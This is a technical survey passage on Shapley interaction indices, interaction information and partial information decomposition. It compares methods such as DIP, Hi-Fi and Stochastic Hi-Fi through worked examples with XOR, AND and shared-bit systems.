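Interaction information takes a joint amount of information and subtracts two single amounts. The Möbius coefficient of a pair takes a joint payoff and subtracts two single payoffs. If the payoff is mutual information, the two are the same number. Let the players be the sources and let v(S) = I(X_S; Y), where X_S stands for the sources in S. Knowing no sources provides no information, so v(∅) = 0 and

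m(12) = I(X1, X2; Y) − I(X1; Y) − I(X2; Y).

This is the interaction information of X1 and X2 about Y, which equals synergy minus redundancy under any definition of redundancy. Likewise, the coefficient of three players is McGill's measure for three sources.

### The pair index as an average

By the chain rule, adding source i to a coalition T raises the payoff by I(Xi; Y | X_T). The second difference of i and j at T is therefore

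I(Xi; Y | X_T, Xj) − I(Xi; Y | X_T),

which is the interaction information of the pair for an observer who already knows the sources in T. The Shapley interaction index (SII) is a weighted average of these conditional interaction informations. It measures how much learning Xj changes what Xi tells us about the target, averaged over what we might already know. Shapley-Taylor at maximum order two averages the same quantities but gives more weight to observers who know little.

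The table applies this to three systems with three sources. The last one is the example from Rauh and colleagues' proof.

| System | Pair, third source unknown | Pair, third source known | SII of the pair | Coefficient of the trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target is the XOR of three fair bits | 0 | +1 | +1/2 | +1 |
| Three copies of the target bit | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | +1 |
| Two bits and their XOR, target is all three | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −1 |

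The trio's coefficient does not distinguish the first two systems. Neither do the Shapley values, which give each source 1/3 of a bit in both. The pair index does distinguish them because it keeps the sign of the second differences, whereas the trio's coefficient subtracts one second difference from the other.

### Negative scores need dependent sources

Interaction information has the same value whichever of the three variables is the target. With X1 as the target, it is

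I(X1; X2 | Y) − I(X1; X2).

If the sources are independent, the subtracted term is zero, so the score equals the other term, which cannot be negative. The score is therefore negative only when the sources depend on each other more strongly before we know the target than they do, on average, after we know it.

The OR gate scored +0.189 bits on independent inputs because knowing the output makes them dependent. If the output is 1 and one input is 0, the other must be 1. Unlike the output payoff, the information payoff cannot give independent inputs a negative interaction, however interchangeable they are.

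With more than two sources, a second difference can be negative even if every pair of sources is independent. In the last row of the table, X1 and X2 are independent, but once their XOR is known, each determines the other, and the second difference is −1. If all the sources are mutually independent, any two stay independent whatever other sources we know. Every second difference is then zero or positive, and so is every pair index that averages them with positive weights.

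A score can be positive even when the inputs are dependent. Suppose two fair bits are equal three times in four and the target is their XOR. Their mutual information is 0.189 bits, but each is independent of the target on its own, so their interaction information is +0.811 bits.

Neurons in the same layer read the same input, so their activations usually depend on each other. A negative score for two neurons may reflect that dependence, so it is only weak evidence that later layers can use either neuron in place of the other.

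### Entropy as the payoff

The entropy of the sources, v(S) = H(X_S), gives a game without any target. The coefficient of a pair is

m(12) = H(X1, X2) − H(X1) − H(X2) = −I(X1; X2),

and the coefficient of three variables is

m(123) = I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | X3).

This is co-information, signed so that redundancy is positive, so it is the negative of interaction information as defined here. For two fair bits and their XOR, the coefficient is 1 for each single bit, 0 for each pair and −1 for the trio, and these add up to the joint entropy of 2 bits. For three copies of one bit, the coefficient is 1 for each single bit, −1 for each pair and 1 for the trio, and the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 bit.

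Jansma reverses the sign for groups with an even number of variables, so that a pair's score is its mutual information with a plus sign. With these signs, as Galas and Sakhanenko point out, the same alternating sum turns entropies into co-informations and back. Jansma's formula for recovering the joint entropy is printed with a plus sign on every term, which would give three copies of a bit 7 bits of entropy. The pair terms need a minus sign.

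With an entropy payoff, the second difference of i and j at T is −I(Xi; Xj | X_T), which is never positive. Pair scores can therefore measure how strongly two variables depend on each other, but they can't identify synergy. For example, every pair has an SII of −1/2 both in a system of two fair bits and their XOR and in a system of three copies of one fair bit, so only the trio's coefficient distinguishes the two systems. Two bits in the XOR system are dependent only when we know the third, while two copies are dependent only when we don't.

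Galas and Sakhanenko also define a measure of dependence called a delta, which sums over only the sets that contain one chosen variable. In game terms, the chosen variable is always present. For three variables, the delta is the second difference of the other two with the chosen one present, which equals minus their mutual information conditional on the chosen one.

Jansma extends the correspondence to single outcomes. If v(S) is the log-probability of the observed values in S, the coefficient of a pair is log₂ [p(x1, x2) / (p(x1) p(x2))]. This is their pointwise mutual information, and its average over all outcomes is the mutual information. The absent variables can take any value here. Jansma's own measure for yes-or-no variables instead holds them at 0, much as a fixed baseline does in a network, and its coefficient for two variables is

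log₂ [p(1,1) p(0,0) / (p(1,0) p(0,1))].

For two fair bits that are equal three times in four, the pointwise mutual information at (1,1) is 0.585 bits, while Jansma's measure gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. So the choice of removal rule affects the result even when there is no network to run. Jansma's coefficients are the same as the interaction strengths in the Ising model, which physicists use for systems of magnetic spins.

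### Games for predictions

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, gives each feature a Shapley value for its effect on a classifier's loss. Watson and colleagues describe its payoff as the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, averaged over all features and labels. For an optimal classifier with conditional removal, this payoff equals I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the features in S and the label, minus a constant. In that case, SAGE divides the mutual information between all the features and the label among the individual features, and interaction indices for the same game are averages of conditional interaction informations.

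A trained classifier is rarely optimal. Its payoff for a coalition falls short of the optimum by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true label probabilities and its predictions. This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the labels with a code designed for the predicted probabilities. The loss game therefore measures what the classifier has learned to use, which can differ from the mutual information in the data. For example, a classifier that predicts "50%" for every XOR problem has the same loss for every coalition, so its inputs have an interaction of 0, although they have 1 bit of synergy about the label.

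LossSHAP is one of several related methods that explain one prediction at a time. For input x with correct label y, its payoff is log p(y | x_S) (or the negative, if it explains the loss). This log probability equals the pointwise mutual information between the label and the features in S, plus a constant. LossSHAP requires the correct label, which may arrive too late. In Watson and colleagues' example of online advertising, an ad shown today may lead to a purchase next week, but the company wants to detect a change in its data immediately.

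The SHAP-KL payoff is the negative KL divergence from the full prediction p(Y | x) to the partial prediction p(Y | x_S), so it doesn't need labels. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues uses negative cross-entropy, which is the LossSHAP payoff averaged over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities under the full prediction. Watson and colleagues proved that these two payoffs differ only by a constant, so they give the same Shapley values and interaction scores.

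Watson and colleagues add a payoff based on uncertainty, v(S) = −H(Y | x_S). To show why this might matter, they take two features X and Z, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a normally distributed target with mean X and standard deviation Z. The usual output payoff gives all the credit to X because Z doesn't affect the expected value. But Z determines how far the target is likely to be from that value, so the uncertainty payoff gives it a nonzero score.

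The AND gate on independent fair bits shows how payoffs based on log-probability differ from those based on uncertainty. The two inputs determine the output, so LossSHAP and SHAP-KL agree here.

| Input | Output | Second difference, LossSHAP or SHAP-KL | Second difference, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.415 | −0.811 |
| (0,1) | 0 | +0.585 | +0.189 |
| (1,0) | 0 | +0.585 | +0.189 |
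| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | +1.189 |
| Average | | +0.189 | +0.189 |

At (1,1), the probability of the true output rises from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 as we learn the inputs. Each input doubles the probability, so their contributions to the log-probability add and there is no interaction. The uncertainty rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit and then falls to 0, because the first 1 makes the output harder to predict and the second determines it. The averages over all input pairs are the same in both columns and equal the interaction information of the gate. The average can therefore be positive even when the inputs are redundant for some predictions, as at (0,0).

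### What a zero contribution means

Watson and colleagues proved that, in these games, adding feature j to a set of features S leaves the payoff unchanged at every possible input exactly when j is conditionally independent of the target given S. Conditional independence means that j provides no further information about the target once we know the features in S. The theorem covers the KL, cross-entropy and uncertainty payoffs.

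For one input, the result is weaker. If j is irrelevant given the particular values x_S, its contribution is zero, but a zero contribution doesn't guarantee that j is irrelevant. Suppose a feature raises the probability of a disease from 30% to 70%. Both probabilities have an entropy of 0.881 bits, so the feature contributes nothing under the uncertainty payoff, even though it reverses the prediction. Under the KL payoff, it contributes 0.489 bits if 70% is also the full prediction. Watson and colleagues proved that exact cancellations of this kind have measure zero, so a randomly chosen distribution almost never has one. They add that near-cancellations may be common in finite samples.

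The theorem does not carry over to interactions. The second difference of an averaged payoff may be zero only because equal amounts of synergy and redundancy have cancelled.

In practice, the uncertainty payoff requires p(Y | x_S) for every coalition, but a trained model provides only p(Y | x) for complete inputs. The usual substitute fills in the absent features, calculates the entropy of each resulting prediction, and averages the entropies. Its Shapley values add up to the uncertainty at x minus the average uncertainty over all inputs, so a positive value means a feature makes this prediction less certain than usual. The theorem on conditional independence does not hold for this substitute, which gives both inputs to XOR a contribution of zero. Their second difference is also zero, so it no longer equals their interaction information.

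With an ensemble of models, the analyst can also split the entropy of a prediction into two payoffs. The average entropy of the members' separate predictions measures noise in the data, and the rest measures disagreement between the members.

### Uncertainty about several outputs

Forecasting models often predict several quantities at once, such as electricity demand in each hour of tomorrow. A feature might change how uncertain each hour is, or it might change how closely the hours move together. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, separate these effects with three games. All three use the averaged entropy of completed predictions, but each applies it to a different part of the output (Y1, …, YT):

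- The marginal game uses the entropy of one output, H(Yt | x), and ignores the others.
- The sequential game uses the entropy that remains in Yt when we know all the earlier outputs.
- The joint game uses the entropy of the whole output vector.

The sequential entropies add up to the joint entropy by the chain rule. Shapley values are linear in the payoff, so a feature's sequential values also add up to its joint value. The marginal values usually have a different total. That total minus the joint value is the feature's Shapley value in a fourth game, whose payoff is the total correlation between the outputs. It measures how much the feature strengthens or weakens the dependence between outputs, compared with an average input.

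Suppose a model predicts two normally distributed outputs, each with a variance of 1. A feature that is on half the time gives them a correlation of 0.866 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Their total correlation is 1 bit when the feature is on and 0 bits when it is off, so the average is 0.5 bits. When the feature is on, its value is +0.5 bits for total correlation and −0.5 bits for joint uncertainty. Its value for each output alone is zero, so an analyst who explained the outputs separately would conclude that the feature does nothing.

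Koenen and colleagues built a similar test with four outputs and four features. One feature, which changed only the correlations, had a marginal value of zero for every output but made the largest negative contribution in the sequential game. Another feature changed only the mean forecast and scored zero in all the games, as it should when the payoff is uncertainty.

They then trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. For one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast and strongly increased the dependence between blocks. They also compared two forecasters of electricity use: DeepAR, a network that predicts one step at a time, and Chronos, a large pretrained model. Their mean absolute errors were almost equal, at 0.127 and 0.13, but effects on the dependence between outputs made up a much larger share of the total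 for Chronos. The size of this difference is unclear because two ways of estimating the entropies gave substantially different shares for Chronos, though they agreed closely for DeepAR.

These experiments score single features, but the same subtraction would work for pairs because interaction indices are also linear in the payoff. Subtracting a pair's joint interaction from the sum of its marginal interactions would give its interaction in the total-correlation game. An analyst could use this to find two inputs that together, but not separately, make the outputs depend on each other.

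### A Shapley value for sets of inputs

In all these games, redundancy can make the score of a pair negative. Ay and colleagues avoid this with a different game, in which the players are sets of inputs. With two inputs, the players are {1}, {2} and {12}, and a set can join only after all its subsets have joined. A coalition represents what an observer knows about the target. The observer always knows how the inputs vary with one another. If the coalition contains {1}, the observer also knows how X1 and the target vary together, and if it contains {12}, the observer also knows how both inputs and the target vary together.

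The payoff of a coalition is the mutual information between the inputs and the target under the highest-entropy joint distribution that agrees with what the observer knows. The distributions of the inputs and of the target are fixed, so this is the least mutual information consistent with the observer's knowledge. Learning more leaves fewer distributions to choose from, so the payoff can't fall when another set joins the coalition. Each set gets its average contribution over all the permitted orders, of which there are two for two inputs and 48 for three.

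With two inputs, {12} always joins last. Its share is the information that remains when the observer knows how each pair of variables is related, which Ay and colleagues call triplewise information. The share of {1} is the ordinary Shapley value of X1 minus half the triplewise information. The k-SII index at order two has the same form, except that it subtracts half the interaction information. So with two inputs, the methods differ only in the amount they assign to the pair.

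The table compares the three shares with interaction information and with synergy under BROJA. In the last row, each input contains one bit of an XOR problem and a copy of a shared bit, and the target contains the XOR answer and the shared bit.

| System | {1} | {2} | {12} | Interaction information | BROJA synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
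| AND | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0 | +0.189 | 0.5 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR and a shared bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

AND has no triplewise information because only one joint distribution matches its pairwise distributions. Its BROJA synergy is 0.5 bits because BROJA does not hold the joint distribution of the inputs fixed. The triplewise share is never larger than BROJA synergy, since it comes from the same minimization with one more constraint. A zero for {12} therefore does not show that the inputs affect the output separately.

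Ay and colleagues gave up redundancy because the identity axiom conflicts with non-negativity. In the example Rauh and colleagues used to prove this conflict, Ay and colleagues' method gives 2/3 of a bit to each single source and zero to every larger set. These shares are non-negative and add up to the correct total of 2 bits.

Averaging divides redundant information among the sources that carry it. If two inputs are copies of the same bit, whichever joins first gets the whole bit, so each gets half a bit on average. Two unrelated bits also give equal shares to the single inputs and nothing to the pair, and only the total differs, at two bits instead of one. The pattern of shares therefore doesn't distinguish redundant inputs from independent ones, which is a serious limitation when looking for backup components.

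### Other ways to divide the information

The equal weights that Ay and colleagues give the orders also need a justification. They proved that their shares are non-negative, add up to the total, treat the inputs symmetrically, give larger sets nothing when the target is a copy of the inputs, and add across independent systems, but other weightings have all these properties too. Equal weights match a generalization of the Shapley value that Faigle and Kern proposed in 1992 for games in which some players must join before others. Its additional axiom requires that when a payoff needs a whole coalition, each member's share is proportional to the number of permitted orders in which that member joins last.

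*Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) examines two families of alternatives. One is random-order values, which use any probability distribution over the permitted orders. Their shares are always non-negative, because adding a set never lowers the payoff. An analyst with a reason to favor some orders could therefore give them more weight.

Sharing values divide the Möbius coefficient of each coalition among its largest sets, those that no other set in the coalition contains. The simplest rule divides it equally, and another divides it in proportion to the number of inputs in each set. Kroupa and colleagues report that both rules can produce negative shares, even when the payoff never falls as a coalition grows. The proportional rule does so only with four or more inputs. Their counterexamples are general games, not games calculated from data,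 so they do not show how often negative shares would occur in practice. Some sharing values outside the random-order family are always non-negative, but nobody has yet fully described them.

Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, question the axiom behind Faigle and Kern's value. They instead require that removing a coalition whose Möbius coefficient is zero leaves every player's share unchanged. Their requirement gives the usual Shapley value when every coalition is allowed, but a different value from Faigle and Kern's in simple games with restricted coalitions. The Shapley value therefore has more than one reasonable extension to sets of inputs, as redundancy has more than one reasonable definition.

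Leaving out redundancy does not save much calculation either. The method of Ay and colleagues gives 7 shares for three inputs, compared with 18 parts in partial information decomposition, and 31 shares for five inputs, compared with 7,579 parts. But calculating the shares requires the payoff of every coalition, and the number of nontrivial coalitions equals the number of parts.

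## What one signed score cannot separate

Interaction information can be zero when synergy and redundancy are both present, because equal amounts cancel. The other coalition values are not enough to determine whether this has happened, since two systems can have the same value for every coalition and still differ in how their sources combine to provide information.

Let A, B and C be independent fair bits. The first source is X1 = (A, B), the second is X2 = (A, C), and the target is Y = (A, B XOR C). Both sources contain A, so either one provides the first bit of the target. The second bit requires B and C together. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses this system to show how one bit of redundancy can hide one bit of synergy. The table compares this system with the two-bit copy, in which each source is a separate fair bit and the target is the pair.

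| System | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit and XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In both systems, each source has a Shapley value of 1 and every interaction index is 0 for the pair. Any other formula that uses only coalition values must also give both systems the same result. Explaining one prediction at a time doesn't distinguish them either. If the payoff is the log-probability that a perfect classifier assigns to the correct answer under conditional removal, then for every input in both systems it is −2 with no sources, −1 with either source alone and 0 with both.

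Some versions of partial information decomposition (PID) can distinguish the two systems. BROJA assigns one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy to the first system and none of either to the copy. I_min and MMI assign one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy to both systems. MMI must give them the same result because it depends only on the coalition values, which are the same for both. BROJA also uses the joint distribution of each source with the target, which shows that the two sources reveal the same half of the target in the first system and different halves in the copy.

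Conditioning on the other source leaves a similar ambiguity. In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) score a feature by the information it adds to a few features it depends on, as a fraction of the information they all carry together. They describe the added information as unique to the feature, but by the PID equations it is unique information plus synergy. In the system with the shared bit, X1 adds 1 bit to the information from X2, and together they carry 2 bits, so X1 scores 1/2, even though the added bit is all synergy under BROJA.

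### Cancellation in explained variance

König and colleagues found the same problem with explained variance as the payoff. Their target is Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation β. They derived

v(1) = v(2) = (1 + β)² + 2c²β²,

v(12) = 2 + 2β + c²(1 + β²).

If c and β are both zero, the features neither interact nor depend on each other, and the values are 1, 1 and 2. If c = √6 and β = 0.5, the values are 5.25, 5.25 and 10.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the target's variance, the two together explain all of it, and the interaction score is 0. In the second case, the product term raises the score by as much as the correlation lowers it.

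The same cancellation occurs in many other settings. Setting v(12) equal to v(1) + v(2) gives c² = 2β(1 + β)/(1 − 3β²), so every positive correlation below about 0.577 has a value of c that cancels it. For β = 0.3, c is about 1.03. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in real data, but correlated features that also interact will usually produce partial cancellation.

### Separating interactions from dependencies

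König and colleagues proposed a method called DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies) to separate the two effects. The analyst fits the best predictor f that uses both features, and also the best predictor of the form g = g1(X1) + g2(X2). The remainder h = f − g is the pure interaction, the part that no sum of separate functions can reproduce. Its average is zero at every value of X1 and at every value of X2, so it contributes nothing to v(1) or v(2). They proved that

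v(12) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − Var(E[g1 | X2]) − Var(E[g2 | X1]) − 2 Cov(g1, g2).

The first term is the interaction's contribution. The next two measure cross-predictability, which is how well each feature predicts the other's effect. The last term depends on the covariance of the two effects, that is, on whether they tend to push the target in the same direction. In the example with c = √6, the score is 2.7 − 0.74 − 1.96 = 0, where cross-predictability accounts for 0.74 and the covariance for 1.96. When c and β are zero, every term is zero.

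The product term in that example has a variance of 7.5, but only 2.7 of it counts as pure interaction. When two features are correlated, their product is partly predictable from the square of either one, so g1 and g2 account for part of it. At a correlation of 0.9, the pure interaction would be only about 1% of the product's variance. DIP therefore measures how much an interaction helps prediction on the given data, which can be very little even when the formula includes a product of the inputs.

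The sign of the score can be misleading because the score can be negative even when the interaction contributes positively. König and colleagues give the example of an OR gate with two fair bits that are equal three-quarters of the time, where the target is 7 if either bit is 1 and −1 otherwise. Each bit alone explains a variance of 9 and both together explain 15, so the score is 15 − 9 − 9 = −3. DIP splits this into +3 from the interaction and −6 from the dependence between the bits. If the bits were independent, the same gate would have a score of +4.

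Dependence can also make a score positive. In another of their examples, a student's exam points are 4X1 + 2X2, where X1 = 1 if the student did the homework and X2 = 1 if the student attended a review session. Students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because most students who attend did not do the homework, and this offsets the two points that attendance adds. Attendance becomes useful once we know who did the homework, an effect statisticians call suppression. The explained variance is 2.25 for homework alone, 0 for attendance alone and 3 for both together, so the score is +0.75 even though the points are a plain sum.

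Redundancy and suppression can also cancel. If the correlation between homework and attendance is −0.8, the explained variances become 1.44, 0.36 and 1.8, and the score is 0. Cross-predictability contributes −3.2 and the covariance +3.2. An analyst who adds these dependence terms would miss both, so the paper's plots show the terms separately.

DIP needs only three additional model fits, however many features are in the two groups it compares. On California house prices, König and colleagues found that longitude and latitude add predictive power mainly through interactions. Proximity to the ocean predicts prices well by itself, but adds little to the other features because they can replace it.

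### The smallest and largest gain

Hi-Fi, short for High-order Interactions for Feature Importance, looks at how a feature's usefulness changes with its context, meaning the set of other features already available to the model. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, define the feature's gain as the reduction in mean squared error when it joins a context. They divide the largest gain into three parts:

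- The unique part is the smallest gain in any context.
- The redundant part is the gain with no other features (the solo gain) minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic part is the largest gain minus the solo gain.

The idea comes from *Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (Stramaglia, Faes and colleagues, 2024). Transfer entropy is the information that the past of one process provides about the next value of another. In the paper's example, X1 and X2 jointly drive X3, which drives X4. The transfer entropy from X1 to X4 is 0.32 nats without conditioning on X2 or X3. It falls to 0 when conditioned on X3, and rises to 1.25 when conditioned on X2. The fall of 0.32 is the redundant part of X1's contribution, the rise of 0.93 is the synergistic part, and the minimum, 0, is the unique part. Conditioning on all the other processes at once would have given 0 and hidden both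 the redundancy and the synergy.

The number of contexts doubles with each added feature, so Hi-Fi usually searches greedily. At each step it adds the feature that changes the gain most, and it stops when the change is no larger than a shuffled copy of the feature could produce. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues also searched every context on their datasets and got the same results.

One test of Hi-Fi used the target Y = a1 + b1 + c + d1·d2 plus a little noise. The model's inputs include a2 and a3, which are correlated with a1, and b2 and b3, which are correlated with b1, but not a1 or b1 themselves. The table gives the ideal values that follow from these correlations if c, d1 and d2 have variance 1.

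| Input | Solo gain | Gain with its partner | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.313 |
| a3 | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.313 |
| b2 | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0 |
| b3 | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0 |
| c | 1 | no partner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 or d2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Their estimates assigned the same roles to the inputs. But a2 and a3 are synergistic because of suppression, and d1 and d2 because the target multiplies them. Hi-Fi counts both effects as synergy. DIP separates the multiplication but groups suppression with redundancy, so Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

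Both groups analyzed the same data on about 6,500 wines. König and colleagues found that residual sugar matters mainly in combination with density. Sugar makes wine denser, but the two have opposite effects on rated quality, so each masks the other's effect. Using Hi-Fi, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues also found the most synergy for density and residual sugar. They fitted the wine data with plain linear regression, which cannot represent interactions, so all of the synergy they found in it must be suppression.

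They also applied Hi-Fi to 4.75 million simulated protons and pions. Momentum had a small unique part but considerable synergy with velocity. This makes physical sense because momentum and velocity together determine a particle's mass, which differs between protons and pions.

### Hi-Fi for a fixed network

Hi-Fi retrains the model for each set of features, so it measures what a model could learn from that set. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to an already trained network. The adapted method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, uses marginal removal with a loss payoff. L(S) is the average loss on one input when draws from a background distribution replace the features outside S. The gain of feature i in context C is L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}), and the method derives the three parts from these gains as in Hi-Fi. For a pair, it calculates the second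 difference of −L in every context. The largest positive value is the pair's synergy, and the size of the most negative value is its redundancy. In the majority vote among three components, a pair's synergy and redundancy are both 1, whereas its Shapley interaction index (SII) is zero.

The method samples coalitions and stores a running average of the loss for each. It uses the same background draws for all four coalitions in a second difference, so that their random errors partly cancel. Sharing the draws reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 3.6 on one synthetic dataset but increased it slightly on three-bit XOR.

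Revealing an extra feature to a masked network can increase its error even when the network is perfect, whereas retraining a suitable model with an extra feature does not. Take an AND gate at the input (1,0), where the correct output is 0, and replace masked bits with fair random bits. The squared loss is 1/4 with both bits masked, 1/2 when only the first is present and 0 when the second is present. The first bit therefore has a gain of −1/4 alone and 0 with the second bit. Its unique part is −1/4, its redundant part is 0 and its synergistic part is +1/4, although the first bit never improves the prediction. The unique part is negative here only because knowing the first bit makes the wrong answer look more likely, whereas Aghilar and colleagues interpret a negative unique part as a sign of substitution or backup.

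### The conflation theorem

Aghilar and colleagues argue that signed pair scores inevitably mix unique, redundant and synergistic effects. According to their theorem, when a network perfectly computes the XOR of three fair bits, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair 0, while SII and k-SII at order two give every pair +1/4 or −1/4. Stochastic Hi-Fi gives each bit unique and redundant parts of 0 and a synergistic part of 1/2.

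The Stochastic Hi-Fi values are correct. If any bit is masked, the network is wrong half the time, so the expected squared loss is 1/2. If all three are present, the loss is 0. A bit's gain is therefore 1/2 when the other two are present and 0 otherwise.

The zeros for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap hold only at maximum order three, where the effect appears in the trio's score. At order two, the pair scores calculated earlier have sizes of 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 for Faith-Shap. The proof assumes that a pair's score under these indices depends only on the pair's own Möbius coefficient, which is false at order two. The zeros result from the choice of maximum order, although Aghilar and colleagues present them as a property of "faithful" indices. In their own theorem, k-SII gives zero at high orders and 1/4 at order two.

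The sign of the SII scores changes from input to input because the theorem's indices are based on the network's output, while its Stochastic Hi-Fi parts are based on the loss. When the loss is the payoff for both, SII gives every pair +1/4 at every input, which correctly indicates synergy.

XOR is also a poor example of a score confusing redundancy with synergy, because it has no redundancy. The system with a shared bit is a better example. The three-part profile loses information that the indices keep. In the XOR of two bits, each bit also has the profile (0, 0, 1/2), and the pair synergy is 1/2 in both systems. At maximum order three, Shapley-Taylor distinguishes them because it scores the pair in one system and the trio in the other. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers a minimal example and is not a general impossibility result.

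### The synthetic tests

They then trained small networks on three synthetic datasets, with five runs for each. To compare methods, they summed the sizes of the unique, synergistic and redundant parts from Stochastic Hi-Fi and divided the total by the size of the pair index. On three-bit XOR, this ratio was 320 for Shapley-Taylor and about 411 for SII, k-SII and Faith-Shap. On a mixture of XOR and AND, the ratio was between 103 and 111.

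The large ratios do not agree with the theorem, which implies a ratio of (1/2)/(1/4) = 2 for SII. A ratio of 411 would require an SII score of about 0.001. Averaging the signed scores over inputs may have made +1/4 and −1/4 cancel, or the comparison may have included pairs with a fourth, irrelevant bit. In any case, a method can raise this ratio by producing larger numbers, so the ratio does not measure accuracy.

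The third dataset is a better test because each feature's role is known. It has a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic trio and one feature that acts alone. The table gives the average correlation between the estimated parts and the true roles.

| Part | Single features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 0.978 | not scored |
| Redundant | 0.185 | 0.261 |
| Synergistic | 0.846 | 0.912 |

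Stochastic Hi-Fi recovered unique and synergistic effects well but largely failed to recover redundancy. For single features, the correlation for redundancy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.464. A likely reason is that the method measures how the network uses the features, whereas their true roles are defined by the data. If a network uses only one of two interchangeable features, masking the other doesn't change the output, so the method finds no redundancy in the network even though the two features are redundant in the data.

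Aghilar and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the background distribution by comparing uniform random bits with values resampled from the data. Across the three datasets, the average change was 0.023 for the unique part, 0.098 for the redundant part and 0.105 for the synergistic part. They consider the results stable, though the changes on the third dataset were larger, at 0.026, 0.184 and 0.190 respectively. Agreement on the XOR data is little evidence of stability, because those data consist of fair bits and the two backgrounds are almost the same distribution.

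### What the extremes leave out

An interaction index averages over all contexts, while the smallest and largest gains each come from a single context. Using single contexts avoids cancellation, but the result no longer depends on how common an effect is. Suppose one output is 1 only when two particular features are present, and another is 1 only when ten particular features are present. Every feature involved has a solo gain of 0 and a largest gain of 1, so its profile is (0, 0, 1) in both cases, even though its Shapley value is 1/2 in the first and 1/10 in the second. Hi-Fi partly compensates by reporting which other features produced the largest gain.

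A single feature's profile can also miss redundancy. In the majority vote, a component's gain is 0 alone, 1 when one other component works and 0 when both others work. Its profile is (0, 0, 1), which shows no redundancy, even though the component is unnecessary when the other two work. The redundant part measures how far the gain falls below the solo gain, so if gains cannot be negative, a component with a solo gain of 0 always has a redundant part of 0. The pair scores do detect the redundancy here.

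Extremes also depend on whether we average over inputs before or after calculating them. Suppose a feature has no effect alone, and its gain with a partner is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. If we average the losses first, the synergistic, redundant and unique parts are all 0. If we calculate a profile for each input and then average the profiles, the synergistic and redundant parts are both 1/2 and the unique part is −1/2. Interaction indices are the same in either order because they are linear in the payoff.

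Adding players to the analysis can lower the smallest gain or raise the largest, but never the reverse, because every earlier context is still available. The redundant and synergistic parts therefore tend to grow with the number of players, even if the network is the same. With masking, the most extreme gain may also come from a context in which the filled-in input is least realistic. An average would give that context little weight.

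### Comparison with partial information decomposition

Hi-Fi uses PID's terms, but its components generally differ from PID's. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compared Hi-Fi with PID using mutual information as the payoff. With two sources, Hi-Fi does satisfy the PID equations. Its synergy is the interaction information when that is positive, its redundancy is the size of the interaction information when that is negative, and at least one of them is always zero. They proved that no other non-negative PID has less redundancy, less synergy or more unique information. MMI is at the opposite extreme, with the most redundancy and synergy and the least unique information.

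Each cell below lists redundancy, the unique information of each source, and synergy.

| System | Hi-Fi | BROJA | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit and XOR | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Two-bit copy | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| AND | 0, 0.311, 0.189 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 |

So with two sources, Hi-Fi has the same limitation as the signed score. It assigns one unique bit to each source in the first row, although that bit is A, which both sources contain. If Hi-Fi gives a positive value for synergy or redundancy between two sources, every non-negative PID gives at least as much, but a zero from Hi-Fi does not rule either out.

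Claims about unique information need the opposite caution. Suppose two sources are copies of a fair bit, each with an independent 10% chance of error. The two copies are equally useful for any decision about the bit, so BROJA assigns no unique information to either. Hi-Fi assigns each copy 0.211 bits of unique information, because a second noisy copy adds information to the first.

Van Santen and colleagues propose a way to separate the effects that cancel. They calculate the interaction information of the highest-entropy distribution with the same pairwise relations, and add the triplewise information, which those relations cannot account for. The sum is −1 + 1 = 0 for the shared bit and XOR, and 0 + 0 for the two-bit copy. But triplewise information misses the synergy of AND, and it is also zero for any three jointly normal variables, whose synergy is always suppression.

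With three or more sources, Hi-Fi can find both redundancy and synergy for the same source, as it did for X1 in the chain of processes. However, it is no longer a PID. In Rauh and colleagues' example, where the target is two fair bits and their XOR, each source provides 1 bit alone and nothing once the other two are known. Hi-Fi therefore gives each source 1 redundant bit, a total of 3 bits for a 2-bit target.

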